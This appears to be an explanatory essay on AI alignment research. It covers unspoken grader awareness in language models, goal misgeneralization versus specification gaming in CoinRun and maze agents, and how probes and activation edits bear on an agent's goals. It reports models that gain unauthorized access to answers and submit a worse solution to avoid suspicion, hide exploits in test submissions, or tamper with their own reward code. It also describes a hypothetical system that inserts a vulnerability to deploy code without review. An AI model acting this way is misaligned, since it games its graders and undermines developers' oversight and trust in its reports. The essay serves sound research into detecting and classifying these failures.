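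To look for unspoken grader awareness, Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the activations at 50 random points in each. A *natural language autoencoder* turned these activations into short descriptions, and another model judged whether they referred to a grader. About 5% of the episodes showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. About 0.5% of all episodes showed what Anthropic calls exploitative awareness, where the model appeared to adapt its behaviour to game the grader. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, so some of those cases may be harmless.

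Both percentages are approximate. The tool can produce descriptions that don't reflect the activations, the judging model can make mistakes, and checking only 50 points per episode may miss cases. A model can also represent its grader without acting to please it, just as the mouse's network can track the cheese without pursuing it. The 5% figure is better evidence that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect awareness of a grader than that the model seeks the grader's approval.

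Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, goes further by testing whether unspoken grader awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic ran these experiments on a different version of the model from the one it released. The awareness was concentrated in coding environments where the company saw a high risk of models exploiting the grader, and it increased during training. Most of it seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work.

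Anthropic made steering vectors by comparing the activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" with those for similar phrases that mentioned grading or exploiting a judge. It then steered the model away from grader awareness, weakly enough that output quality hardly suffered. In its messages to users, the steered model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. The reward for behaviour in these environments also fell, most of all with the vector made from the phrase that described exploiting a judge most specifically.

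This is causal evidence that the model's representation of a grader helped produce behaviour that graders reward. The measured effects were on presentation, and Anthropic didn't see serious misbehaviour increase when it suppressed the model's awareness of a grader. Anthropic says it didn't test whether strengthening that awareness makes the model cheat more.

The steering result still allows two explanations. The model may add these phrases because it expects a grader to like them, or it may have learned to produce them out of habit whenever it sees any sign of a training environment. Changing what the model believes the grader likes would distinguish the two. A reward-seeking model should stop declaring its obedience if it believes the grader dislikes such declarations, while a model acting only from habit should continue.

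Another experiment in the same system card suggests that grader awareness only partly explains the habits, and that some other feature of the training prompts also encourages them. When Anthropic edited the prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness decreased only modestly.

### Finding a goal that nobody has named

The researchers who ran all these tests already suspected that the model might care about its grader. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find such a goal without being told what to look for. As Højmark and colleagues note, the experiment used synthetic documents in a closely related way. The documents taught a model about invented biases in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One such bias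 was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that this training had left out. The planted objective was therefore to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly.

Four teams examined the model without knowing about this objective. Three could inspect the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing behaviour, and using *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations down into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and had no access to the training data, did not find the objective.

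The result supports giving auditors more than chat access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. The training data also included documents describing the biases that the model exploited. If a model becomes a reward-seeker through ordinary reinforcement learning, its training data may contain nothing so explicit, and interpretability tools may not make up for that. Anthropic could not measure grader awareness in Claude Mythos 5 with sparse autoencoders, although its other methods had detected it.

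## Weighing behavioural and internal evidence when they disagree

In the platform game CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of a trained agent had learned different proxies. The *actor*, which is the agent's policy, chooses its moves. The *critic* estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. Training uses both parts, but deleting the critic afterwards would not change the agent's moves.

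During training, the critic's estimates help decide which moves to reinforce. Let $V(s)$ be its estimate in situation $s$. If a move leads to situation $s'$ and earns reward $r$, the basic comparison is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later reward and was 0.999 in CoinRun. A positive $\delta$ makes the move more likely in future. Suppose the estimate rises from 6 to 7 and no reward arrives. Then $\delta = 0.999\times7-6\approx0.99$, so training reinforces the move although the agent earned nothing by it. The real algorithm combines these differences over many steps, but the consequence is the same: the critic's mistakes can become the actor's habits.

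### Two proxies in one agent

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels affected the estimates most. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they note that the coin might still matter somewhat.

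When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the actor reached it 114 times and went through every time. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall and was lower beyond it. An agent that sought the places its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The researchers conclude that the actor's proxy is moving right and the critic's is reaching the wall.

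Neither of these is "the agent's goal" without qualification. In training, the coin was always beside the wall, so a high estimate there accurately predicted reward. The training levels never ended without a coin and never had space beyond the wall. The critic's error therefore looks more like a false belief about where reward comes from than a wish to be at the wall, and in any case the critic doesn't choose the agent's actions. The actor does, but "move right" may be only a habit, learned partly through the critic's estimates.

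An actor and a critic can need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The actor needs only to tell good parts from defective ones, but a critic would also need to know how many parts are left to forecast the total reward. Garcin and colleagues used the same training algorithm and game suite as the CoinRun experiment, and found that the actor and critic specialized when they had separate networks. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's carried 20% less.

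The CoinRun agents' actor and critic shared one network, each with a small separate part on top. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that when the critic's training signal dominates, the shared features may become good for predicting reward but poor for choosing actions. So a probe that finds the coin or the wall in the shared layers may be detecting information that only the critic uses. The mouse's network has the same design, so its record of the cheese could also have served only the critic. Mini and colleagues ruled this out by showing that editing the record changed the mouse's moves.

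### Does the CoinRun agent register the coin?

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a stronger conclusion, that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The researchers trained two programs to decide when the agent should hand control to an expert. The first received the game image, and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The second received only the agent's activations from the layer just before its output. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin in view and 13.4% of the time without it, mostly near ledges.

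The behavioural evidence, however, weakly suggests that the coin influenced the agent. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would have. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a newly trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. But this newly trained agent also got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, so any influence the coin had was weak.

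If the coin affects an agent's moves, it must change something in the last layer before the output, because every move depends on that layer. "Not at all" is therefore too strong for such an agent. Trinh and colleagues trained their own agent, which may differ from the others. Their second program could also do well without finding the coin, because many of the coins lay on ledges and calling for help near ledges worked well by itself. A probe trained directly to detect the coin would be a better test.

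Trinh and colleagues also tried calling the expert whenever the agent was unsure of its next move. Most of those calls came at the far right wall, and they suggest the agent may realize there is no coin. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that it doesn't represent coins. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended at the wall, so an agent still playing there is in an unfamiliar situation.

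### Five kinds of disagreement

Behaviour and internals can come apart in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Disagreement | Example | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, different internals | Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents all found the yellow line, but apparently by different colour grids | The agents may part ways in a new test, so each network needs its own |
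| Intended target represented but not pursued | The mouse's network tracks the cheese while the mouse walks past it | The network detected the target; the fault lies in what it did with that information |
| Information readable, but edits have no effect | Probes read a rough map from single layers of a language model, but patching those layers never changed its move | The information is present, but nobody has shown that the model uses it there |
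| An edit works, but perhaps through a path the network doesn't normally use | Liu and Chen's planted paths gave right answers when an edit activated them | The edit can control the behaviour, but may not explain it |
| A wrong action that is right on the agent's own picture of the world | A language model moved away from the goal but towards its place on the decoded map | The goal may be right and the belief wrong, if the decoded map is accurate |

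Agents that behave alike may have different beliefs as well as different goals. For example, the past behaviour of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI fits several beliefs about how the treatments would work under new conditions. If the AI made what looked like the wrong choice under those conditions, an observer could easily blame its goal when the cause was a mistaken belief.

The risk of an edit working through an unused path depends on how the researcher found the edit. Liu and Chen used a search to learn which direction in the activations to patch, rewarding it for producing the expected answer. On a task with gendered pronouns, between 81% and 100% of the search's successes relied mainly on planted paths when these pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, even though the model's ordinary path was also available. On GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut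 this share from nearly all to under 5%. Liu and Chen had built the planted paths to be effective, so the figures don't measure how common such paths are in ordinary models, but they do show that an edit optimized for its effect needs more checking than a patch copied whole from another input.

### What counts as a goal

Some of these disagreements persist because researchers mean different things by "goal". On one view, a system's goal is whatever best predicts its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of describing a system the *intentional stance*. For example, we treat a chess program as wanting to win because doing so lets us predict its next move. On this view, several descriptions of a system's goal can be equally valid if each predicts its behaviour well.

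Shah and colleagues based their definition of a goal on Dennett's idea. Under their definition, a goal is relative to a setting, and a model can have several at once. The mouse in its training mazes has both the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner, because it does both well, and there is no further fact about which one it "really" has. Moving the cheese creates a new setting, in which at most one of these descriptions may still fit.

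This makes the definition easy to apply, but it would also assign the same goals in training to both of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical systems, one that does its task as intended and one that pretends to until it is safe to stop. A developer deciding whether to deploy one of them needs to know which it is before its behaviour reveals it.

On the other view, a goal is something represented inside the system. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that interpreting an AI system requires identifying its *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that something is true or wanting it to become true. Finding the relevant concepts isn't enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the whole proposition is known, the system might believe it, want it or be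 supposing it for the sake of argument. Anthropic's readings of unspoken grader awareness, for example, don't show whether the model wants the grader's approval or only expects to be graded.

Chalmers distinguishes two common ways to determine what an internal state represents. One looks at what the state correlates with in the world (*information*), and the other looks at what it makes the system do (*use*). Probes rely on information, while edits to the state test use. He considers probes suited to belief-like states, but sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent knowledge of the goals. For example, a researcher can train a probe on the mouse's cheese channels using the cheese's true position in each maze as labels, but has no such labels for the mouse's true goals.

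The two views overlap, because Chalmers also makes behaviour part of his test for desire. A goal in his broad sense doesn't require consciousness, and he allows that even a thermostat has one. His rough principle is that a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. By this principle, the CoinRun critic's high estimate at the wall doesn't count as a desire to be there, because the agent doesn't act to stay. Chalmers adds the clause about beliefs to the behavioural view, so an observer also needs some evidence of what the agent takes to be true.

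### The case against measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that neither behavioural nor internal evidence measures goal-directedness objectively. They say such a measure shows only how well a chosen formal description fits a system.

Part of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse might want this particular piece of cheese or any piece, and it might or might not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. They are right that no finite set of tests settles every version, because we can always add another condition. But a tester seldom needs to settle them all. If two versions predict different moves in a situation that matters, a decorrelation test can separate them. If they predict the same moves in every such situation, the choice between them makes no practical difference.

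Two further objections concern internal evidence. First, different systems, or even different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways, which philosophers call *multiple realizability*. Second, a goal may depend partly on the world outside the system. A mouse trained to find cheese might register only that it is looking for something yellow. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents come close to a real example, since they apparently found a yellow line by its green component alone. Such a network may contain nothing that corresponds to "yellow line", although training rewarded reaching yellow lines.

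Rajcic and Søgaard tested whether a probe could identify a network's goal from its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved telling two clusters of points apart, but the clusters differed between tasks. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict which task each network had learned from its raw weights. Neither type did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the classifiers' own biases could be responsible, but argue that the more fundamental reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

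A network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain the answer in some form. Running the network on points from each task would show which task it sorts correctly. If one network could sort both, a probe would have no difference to find. The experiment therefore shows only that these classifiers couldn't extract the answer from a raw list of weights.

A tiny network shows why that is hard. Suppose it multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each either 1 or −1. One task requires the product $ab$ to be positive, and the other requires it to be negative. If training is equally likely to produce either of the two suitable pairs, then $a$ is positive half the time in both tasks, and so is $b$. Neither weight alone carries information about the task, but their product always identifies it. Larger networks have many more equivalent forms. Reordering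 20 hidden units, along with their connections, gives about $2.4\times10^{18}$ sets of weights that compute the same function.

A probe of activations mostly avoids this problem because it stays within one network. Mini and colleagues watched the same channel 55 in every maze, whereas the fifty-fifth weight in one of Rajcic and Søgaard's networks may be unrelated to the fifty-fifth weight in another. Chalmers describes how researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the state of the board from its activations. When they edited the activations to turn a black tile white, the network made moves suited to the altered board. The network's representation of the board is a belief-like state, not a goal, but the case shows that probes can read internal states that the network uses.

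The experiment also has little to do with goals in the ordinary sense, because the networks sorted points and never had to choose between outcomes. Its result is more relevant to training a goal detector on some networks and applying it to others. A probe that works on one mouse may fail on a second mouse trained with a different random seed, even if the two behave identically. On Chalmers's account, activations hold the attitudes active at a given moment, while weights hold the standing ones. A detector for standing goals would therefore have to handle the many equivalent forms that these classifiers could not.

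Rajcic and Søgaard recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead, without assuming that anything inside an agent corresponds to a goal. They concede that people will use AI systems in ways that today's simulations don't cover.

### Choosing which evidence to trust

How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on the question. For predicting what an agent will do in a new setting, its behaviour in the tests that most resemble that setting should usually count most. At CoinRun's permeable wall, the critic's estimates would have suggested that the agent would stop, whereas its record of running right correctly suggested that it would keep going. Internal evidence deserves more weight when no realistic test is possible or when the agent might recognize one. It also helps when the new setting will expose a difference that past tests didn't. For example, knowing that an agent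 relies on the green grid would help predict that it will follow a green line.

Evidence from editing activations should count for more than behaviour or probes in explaining why an agent acts as it does, provided that the edited activations stay close to natural ones and the edits work through the network's usual path. Without such edits, it is plausible but unconfirmed that the mistakes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* occurred because the model misperceived the grid.

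When repairing an agent, internal evidence can suggest what to change, but only behaviour in new environments shows whether the change worked. Makelov and colleagues explain how a small edit to a language model's weights can change a fact it states even if those weights never stored the fact. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the edited weights were the source of the fault. The edit may also change less than it appears to. Chalmers describes edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advise flying to Rome to see it. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not name the Eiffel Tower.

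The critic matters again if the designers repair the agent by training it further. If the designers of the CoinRun agent start placing the coin at random and resume training, the critic's high estimates near the wall will keep reinforcing moves to the right, including moves past the coin, until training corrects them. Garcin and colleagues found that a separate critic biases the actor's updates and affects which experiences the agent collects. Correcting the critic may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could misgeneralize even with a critic that had learned the true value of every situation. The designers should therefore check the critic's estimates during the repair and judge the result by what the actor does.

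## Deciding between specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Decorrelation tests, probes and edits to activations can show which goal an agent pursues. Whether its failure is specification gaming or goal misgeneralization also depends on what the designers rewarded and how that reward scores the agent's behaviour in the test.

### One mouse with three training histories

The two laboratories described earlier could end up with identical mice, although one rewards reaching the cheese and the other, because of a bug, rewards reaching the corner. A third laboratory relies on a human rater, which makes it harder to decide whether its mouse shows specification gaming or goal misgeneralization. All three laboratories want a mouse that finds cheese, and all three put the cheese in the corner of every training maze. When the cheese is down a side branch in a test maze, each mouse walks past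 the turning and stops in the empty corner. Langosco and colleagues trained the first mouse, and the other two are hypothetical.

| What earned reward | Training run that ends at the cheese in the corner | Test run that ends in the empty corner | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the cheese | Full reward | No reward | Goal misgeneralization |
| Being in the corner (hypothetical) | Full reward | Full reward | Flawed specification |
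| Approval from a rater who judged only training runs (hypothetical) | Full reward | Undefined | Open |

Call the three reward rules $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_3$. For every training run $x$,

$$R_1(x)=R_2(x)=R_3(x).$$

Training with the same random seed therefore produces the same network each time. But on the test run $x^*$, $R_1(x^*)=0$, $R_2(x^*)=1$ and $R_3(x^*)$ is undefined.

In the third history, the rater approved every run that ended at the cheese. If the designers now showed the rater the test run, the rater might reject it because the mouse left the cheese behind, which would make the failure goal misgeneralization. A rater who had only checked where the mouse stopped might approve it, which would make the specification flawed. Both answers fit all the training ratings. If there were ten such kinds of run that the rater had never seen, and the rater could approve or reject each, $2^{10}=1{,}024$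 different rules would fit those ratings.

The designers could ask the rater now, but the answer might depend on whether they showed the whole run or only the final picture. The test run was a failure because the designers wanted the agent to get the cheese, but that doesn't decide between the labels, since specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are both failures.

### Four questions, in order

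The questions below apply to a failure, meaning behaviour that the designers don't want, once tests have shown what goal the agent was pursuing.

1. **Was the feedback right on every training input?** If not, the specification was at fault in training. The remaining questions still matter, because the agent may also have generalized badly.
2. **Is the training reward defined on the test input?** If not, the label stays open unless someone states how they are extending the reward.
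3. **Does the reward score the behaviour high?** If so, the specification is flawed. If the score is low, the failure may be goal misgeneralization.
4. **Could the agent have done the intended task in the test?** If it could, and it competently pursued something else, the failure is goal misgeneralization. Otherwise it is a capability failure.

For the first question, designers who use human raters or model graders usually have to check a sample of the training scores. If 150 randomly chosen scores are all right, the share of wrong ones could still be about 2%, since $0.98^{150}\approx0.05$. Errors this rare might matter if they all favour the same goal. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels changed the agent's behaviour a lot.

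Finding some wrong feedback doesn't show that it caused the failure. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) suggests measuring how much the designers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. If a few easily corrected rewards had a large effect, those rewards caused the failure. If the agent would have misbehaved under almost any reasonable rewards, its inductive biases are the cause.

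The third question needs a benchmark for "high", because an agent can game a reward without maximizing it. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for an early Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers but submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious. A check for perfect scores alone would have missed this. A better benchmark is the score the agent could have earned by doing the task honestly.

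An agent might tamper with the machinery that computes or stores its reward, and so receive a high reward for behaviour that the original rule would score low. Ngo puts such cases in a third category, *tampering failures*. To answer the third question, the designers should therefore score the behaviour with an untouched copy of the reward process and record any tampering separately.

The questions apply to individual failures, not to whole agents. The mouse studied by Mini and colleagues reached the cheese in most of its test runs, so only the remaining runs need a label. Some of those may be goal misgeneralization, while in others the mouse got stuck.

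If training never stops, researchers also have to decide which inputs count as training and which as test. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. They counted everything the agent had experienced up to a given moment as training data. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. It later became good enough to destroy nearly all the trees, and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

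If we draw the line just before the trees ran out, the reward had been right throughout and the agent's next actions led to a low total reward, so the first three answers point to goal misgeneralization. The fourth is less clear. Shah and colleagues treat this as goal misgeneralization, and the agent certainly could chop more slowly. But it did so only after a long period of further training, which makes it harder to say that it was already capable of chopping sustainably.

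### Where the published criteria disagree

Researchers use at least four criteria to separate the two faults, and they don't all agree about the three mice.

| Criterion | Cheese rewarded | Corner rewarded | Rater saw only training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent behaviour that gets low training reward in the test | Goal misgeneralization | Not goal misgeneralization | No verdict |
| Correct feedback in training, but competent pursuit of another goal | Goal misgeneralization | Depends on what counts as correct | Goal misgeneralization |
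| Incorrect or underspecified specification | Underspecified | Both | Underspecified, possibly also incorrect |
| Main cause of the behaviour | Inductive biases | Inductive biases | Inductive biases |

The first criterion comes from Langosco and colleagues and is easy to apply when the reward is a program that can run on any maze. They call the training reward the "intended objective", which is accurate in their experiments but misleading when the reward is wrong. Suppose a grader rewards finishing a task no matter what, and a model leaves the task unfinished to keep a promise, as its developers would want. The model acts competently and gets a low reward, so by this criterion it has misgeneralized. Ngo avoids this result by also requiring that the behaviour be undesirable.

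Shah and colleagues use the second criterion. They describe goal misgeneralization as happening when the specification is correct, and also when the agent received correct feedback during training. These descriptions usually agree, but they conflict for the mouse that earned reward for being in the corner. All its feedback was correct because the cheese was always in the corner, yet the reward code was wrong. The mouse misgeneralized if only the feedback counts, but the specification was at fault if the code counts.

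They also require the agent to be capable of the intended task. Langosco and colleagues do not, so they would count a mouse that could recognize cheese only in the corner as a case of goal misgeneralization.

The third criterion comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. Under this criterion, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can overlap. The corner-rewarded mouse fits both, because its reward was incorrect and its training mazes didn't distinguish the cheese from the corner. The paper argues that examining a model is enough to assess whether it is misaligned on a given input. That is plausible, but the example of the three identical mice shows that examining a model isn't enough to find the source of its misalignment.

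The word "underspecified" is also ambiguous on its own. The Google DeepMind paper associates it with goal misgeneralization, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* names under-specification as a frequent cause of goal *misspecification*, its term for a training objective that fails to capture what the designers want.

Ngo offers the fourth criterion as a way around the undefined reward. We can ask how the original reward would score new behaviour when the setting is similar to training, such as playing Go against a person instead of a program. In a very different setting, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators. Moreover, if training has ended, the reward a rule would have given in the test can't have influenced the agent. Ngo therefore classifies failures by whether they came mainly from incorrect training rewards or from inductive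 biases, while conceding that both contribute to everything an agent does.

By this criterion, all three mice have the same fault, because they all received the same correct rewards. A mouse would have a different fault only if it had received wrong rewards during training. For example, if the cheese had sometimes been elsewhere in training and the faulty code had still rewarded the corner, the designers could have changed what the mouse learned by correcting those rewards.

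This is the best of the four accounts of where the network came from. It implies that the second laboratory has to move the cheese out of the corner as well as correct its code, because correcting the code alone would train exactly the same mouse again.

Once training resumes in new mazes, a rule that rewards touching the cheese would correct the mouse, whereas a rule that rewards reaching the corner would reinforce its mistake. This is a good reason to keep calling the second history a flawed specification, even though the flaw played no part in producing the network. A useful report states both whether the rewards in training were right and what reward the rule gives in the test.

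### Doubts about the two-way division

Distinguishing specification gaming from goal misgeneralization assumes that there is a fact about what the designers specified. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines the *specified goal* as roughly what the reward process rewards, including in situations that never came up. But Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify a single such goal, because the answer depends on where we draw the boundary of the reward process.

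How we classify the mouse that earned reward for being in the corner depends on what we count as the reward process. If it is only the code, the specified goal is the corner, and the mouse pursues it. Carlsmith calls a model that pursues the specified goal a *training saint*, even if the designers specified the wrong thing. If the reward process also includes the engineers, who would fix the bug as soon as they saw a mouse rewarded in an empty corner, the specified goal is the cheese, and the mouse has learned the wrong goal.

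A related dispute concerns the training environment. *Outer misalignment* and *inner misalignment* are older names for roughly the same two faults, the first in the reward and the second in what the agent learned from it. The essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if training successfully optimizes its objective, any failure to generalize to deployment is an outer failure. On this view, the designers of the original mouse are at fault for choosing training mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. Krakovna and colleagues' use of "specification" leads to a similar result because it includes the training environment.

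*On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* proposes settling such cases by first deciding which responsibilities belong to the reward function and which to the training process. People expect a system with a narrow task to learn not to kidnap anyone even if neither its reward nor its training data covers kidnapping, but they may expect the designers of a general system to cover it in one or the other. This is sensible advice, and it means that some disagreements about which label applies are disagreements about responsibility. In the original mouse example, both sides would recommend varying where the cheese lies.

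Nate Soares, in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), objects that the word "misgeneralization" is used for two different problems. In both of his examples, an AI tells jokes and buys flowers during training and so seems to want people to be happy. The first AI pursues something like happiness, but its concept is wrong in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough it locks people in cells and drugs them. The second has only a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to produce kind behaviour in training.

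The mazes contain milder versions of both. An agent that finds a yellow line by its green component has a target close to the right one but wrong for some colours. A mouse that goes up and right by habit never had a target resembling cheese. Soares argues that fixing the first AI means giving it a more accurate concept, while fixing the second means getting it to care about a single concept at all. "Misgeneralization" fits the second case especially badly, because it suggests the AI had the right concept and extended it wrongly.

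Commenters on Soares's essay defend the term "misgeneralization". One says that "generalization" can mean how an agent acts in situations it didn't meet in training, and that "mis" is relative to what the programmer wanted. Another takes the agent's goal to be whichever one best describes its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. These definitions work, but they don't answer Soares's practical point that two agents with the same label may need different repairs.

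A co-author on Langosco and colleagues' paper also replied, and would not call the first example goal misgeneralization. If training rewards making people happy, an AI that drugs them does well by that reward, so the fault is in the specification. Another commenter thought it seemed to matter whether the drugged people really count as happy. This is the same problem as the rater's. If nobody has settled how the reward applies to drugged people, the co-author's classification assumes one way of applying it.

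The same author sees flaws in the paper's definition. An agent's goal might concern parts of the world that the training environment doesn't contain, but the reward is defined only for states of that environment. The author also considers it dubious in general to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution, but knows of no alternative that avoids similarly serious flaws.

### Classifying a reward-seeking model

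Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization describe how behaviour relates to a reward, whereas reward-seeking describes what drives the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from simpler forms of specification gaming. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to circle endlessly, crashing into targets for points, instead of finishing the race. The agent gamed its reward without any concept of a grader, so it wasn't a reward-seeker.

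A reward-seeking model can fit either label, depending on the setting:

- **The graders made mistakes in training, and the model learned to exploit them.** The answer to the first question is no, and this is specification gaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the experiment in which models became better at convincing evaluators, but not at being correct, as goal misspecification.
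- **The graders were right throughout training, but the same grader has a blind spot that the model finds later.** The reward scores the new behaviour high, so the specification is flawed, as it was for the mouse that earned reward in the corner.
- **The model is wrong about what its grader rewards.** It competently produces what it expects the grader to like, and scores low. If the training feedback was right and the model could have done the intended task, this is goal misgeneralization. Højmark and colleagues note that current models do make such mistakes, and that further training usually reduces them.
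- **There is no grader.** Approval is then undefined, and so is the reward. Developers could run the old grader on records of the model's behaviour, but they would be choosing how to extend the reward.

A reward-seeker that understands its grader scores highly wherever the grader operates. Its behaviour will therefore seldom count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' criterion, even if the training feedback was perfect and approval was never the intended goal. Shah and colleagues' emphasis on correct feedback fits that case better.

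Belief tests give evidence about what a model pursues, but they don't answer these questions. The late o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed its grader rewarded. Identifying the fault in its training requires checking the training records to see whether the real graders had rewarded broken commitments or similar shortcuts.

A high score in an evaluation doesn't answer the third question either. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by the evaluation group METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the task's hidden tests. The model gamed METR's evaluation, but METR's score isn't the reward used to train it. To explain where the behaviour came from, someone would have to check whether OpenAI's training graders had rewarded similar exploits.

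Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can also contribute to the same failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment in which models were trained in environments that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their own reward. The training feedback was wrong, but the tampering also depended on how the models generalized from flattery.

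The same paper describes a hypothetical coding system that earns reward each time developers put one of its code changes into use. The system learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code, and some of the changes rewarded in training have subtle faults. Once it has more permissions and less oversight, it inserts a vulnerability that lets it put its own code into use without review. By the four questions, this is specification gaming, because the reward was wrong in training and the new behaviour still scores highly under it. The paper classifies it as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, because the training rewards fitted more than one goal and inductive biases determined which one the system learned.

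### What internal evidence adds

Internal evidence can't show which of the three histories a mouse had, but it can help us answer the fourth question and choose a repair. For example, the cheese channels in the mouse's network make it more likely that the mouse could reach the cheese in the test, and that some training with the cheese placed elsewhere would be enough to correct the mouse's behaviour.

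For language models, the most useful question is whether the network represents the reward process itself and acts on that representation. The CoastRunners agent had no such representation, so rewarding it for finishing the race should remove its incentive to circle. A model that reasons about its grader may look for other grading errors after one is corrected. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against such a model's bad behaviour may only change its beliefs about what graders reward in the training settings. They cite preliminary support from an earlier study, in which training against misbehaviour generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

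It may also matter which part of the reward process the model pursues. Carlsmith distinguishes the data that reach the evaluator, the evaluator's rating and the number stored in memory. These nearly always agree in training, but a model that pursues a high rating might try to manipulate its evaluators, while one that pursues a high stored number might try to change it directly. Carlsmith also distinguishes a model that tries to satisfy the process that trained it from one that tries to satisfy whatever process is currently in use. Only the second has a reason to change its behaviour when the developers improve their grader.

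Internal evidence can also guide the search for wrong feedback. Højmark and colleagues used linear probes on Claude Fable 5 and report that the model represented training environments that were easier to exploit differently from harder ones, and that this difference grew during training. Developers who have too many training scores to check could start with the environments the model represents as easy to exploit. However, the probes don't show that the model exploited any particular environment, or that the graders gave wrong rewards in it.

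Some repairs can make an agent's behaviour worse if it has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what is rewarding. Improving its model of the world would normally make it more competent in new situations, but if its model of reward is biased, the improvement helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. Similarly, teaching the mouse to navigate unfamiliar mazes better would make it reach the wrong corner more often.

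Developers can also change the instructions instead of the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell a model during training to do the bad thing the grader rewards, so that exploiting the grader no longer violates their instructions. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalization.

Better interpretability tools could eventually change how some failures are classified. Ngo discusses speculative proposals to base rewards on a network's activations as well as its actions. If these worked, designers could penalize a model for representing its grader in the wrong way even when its output was right. Rewarding a good answer given for a bad reason would then count as a mistake in the feedback, so some failures that now count as goal misgeneralization would become failures of specification.
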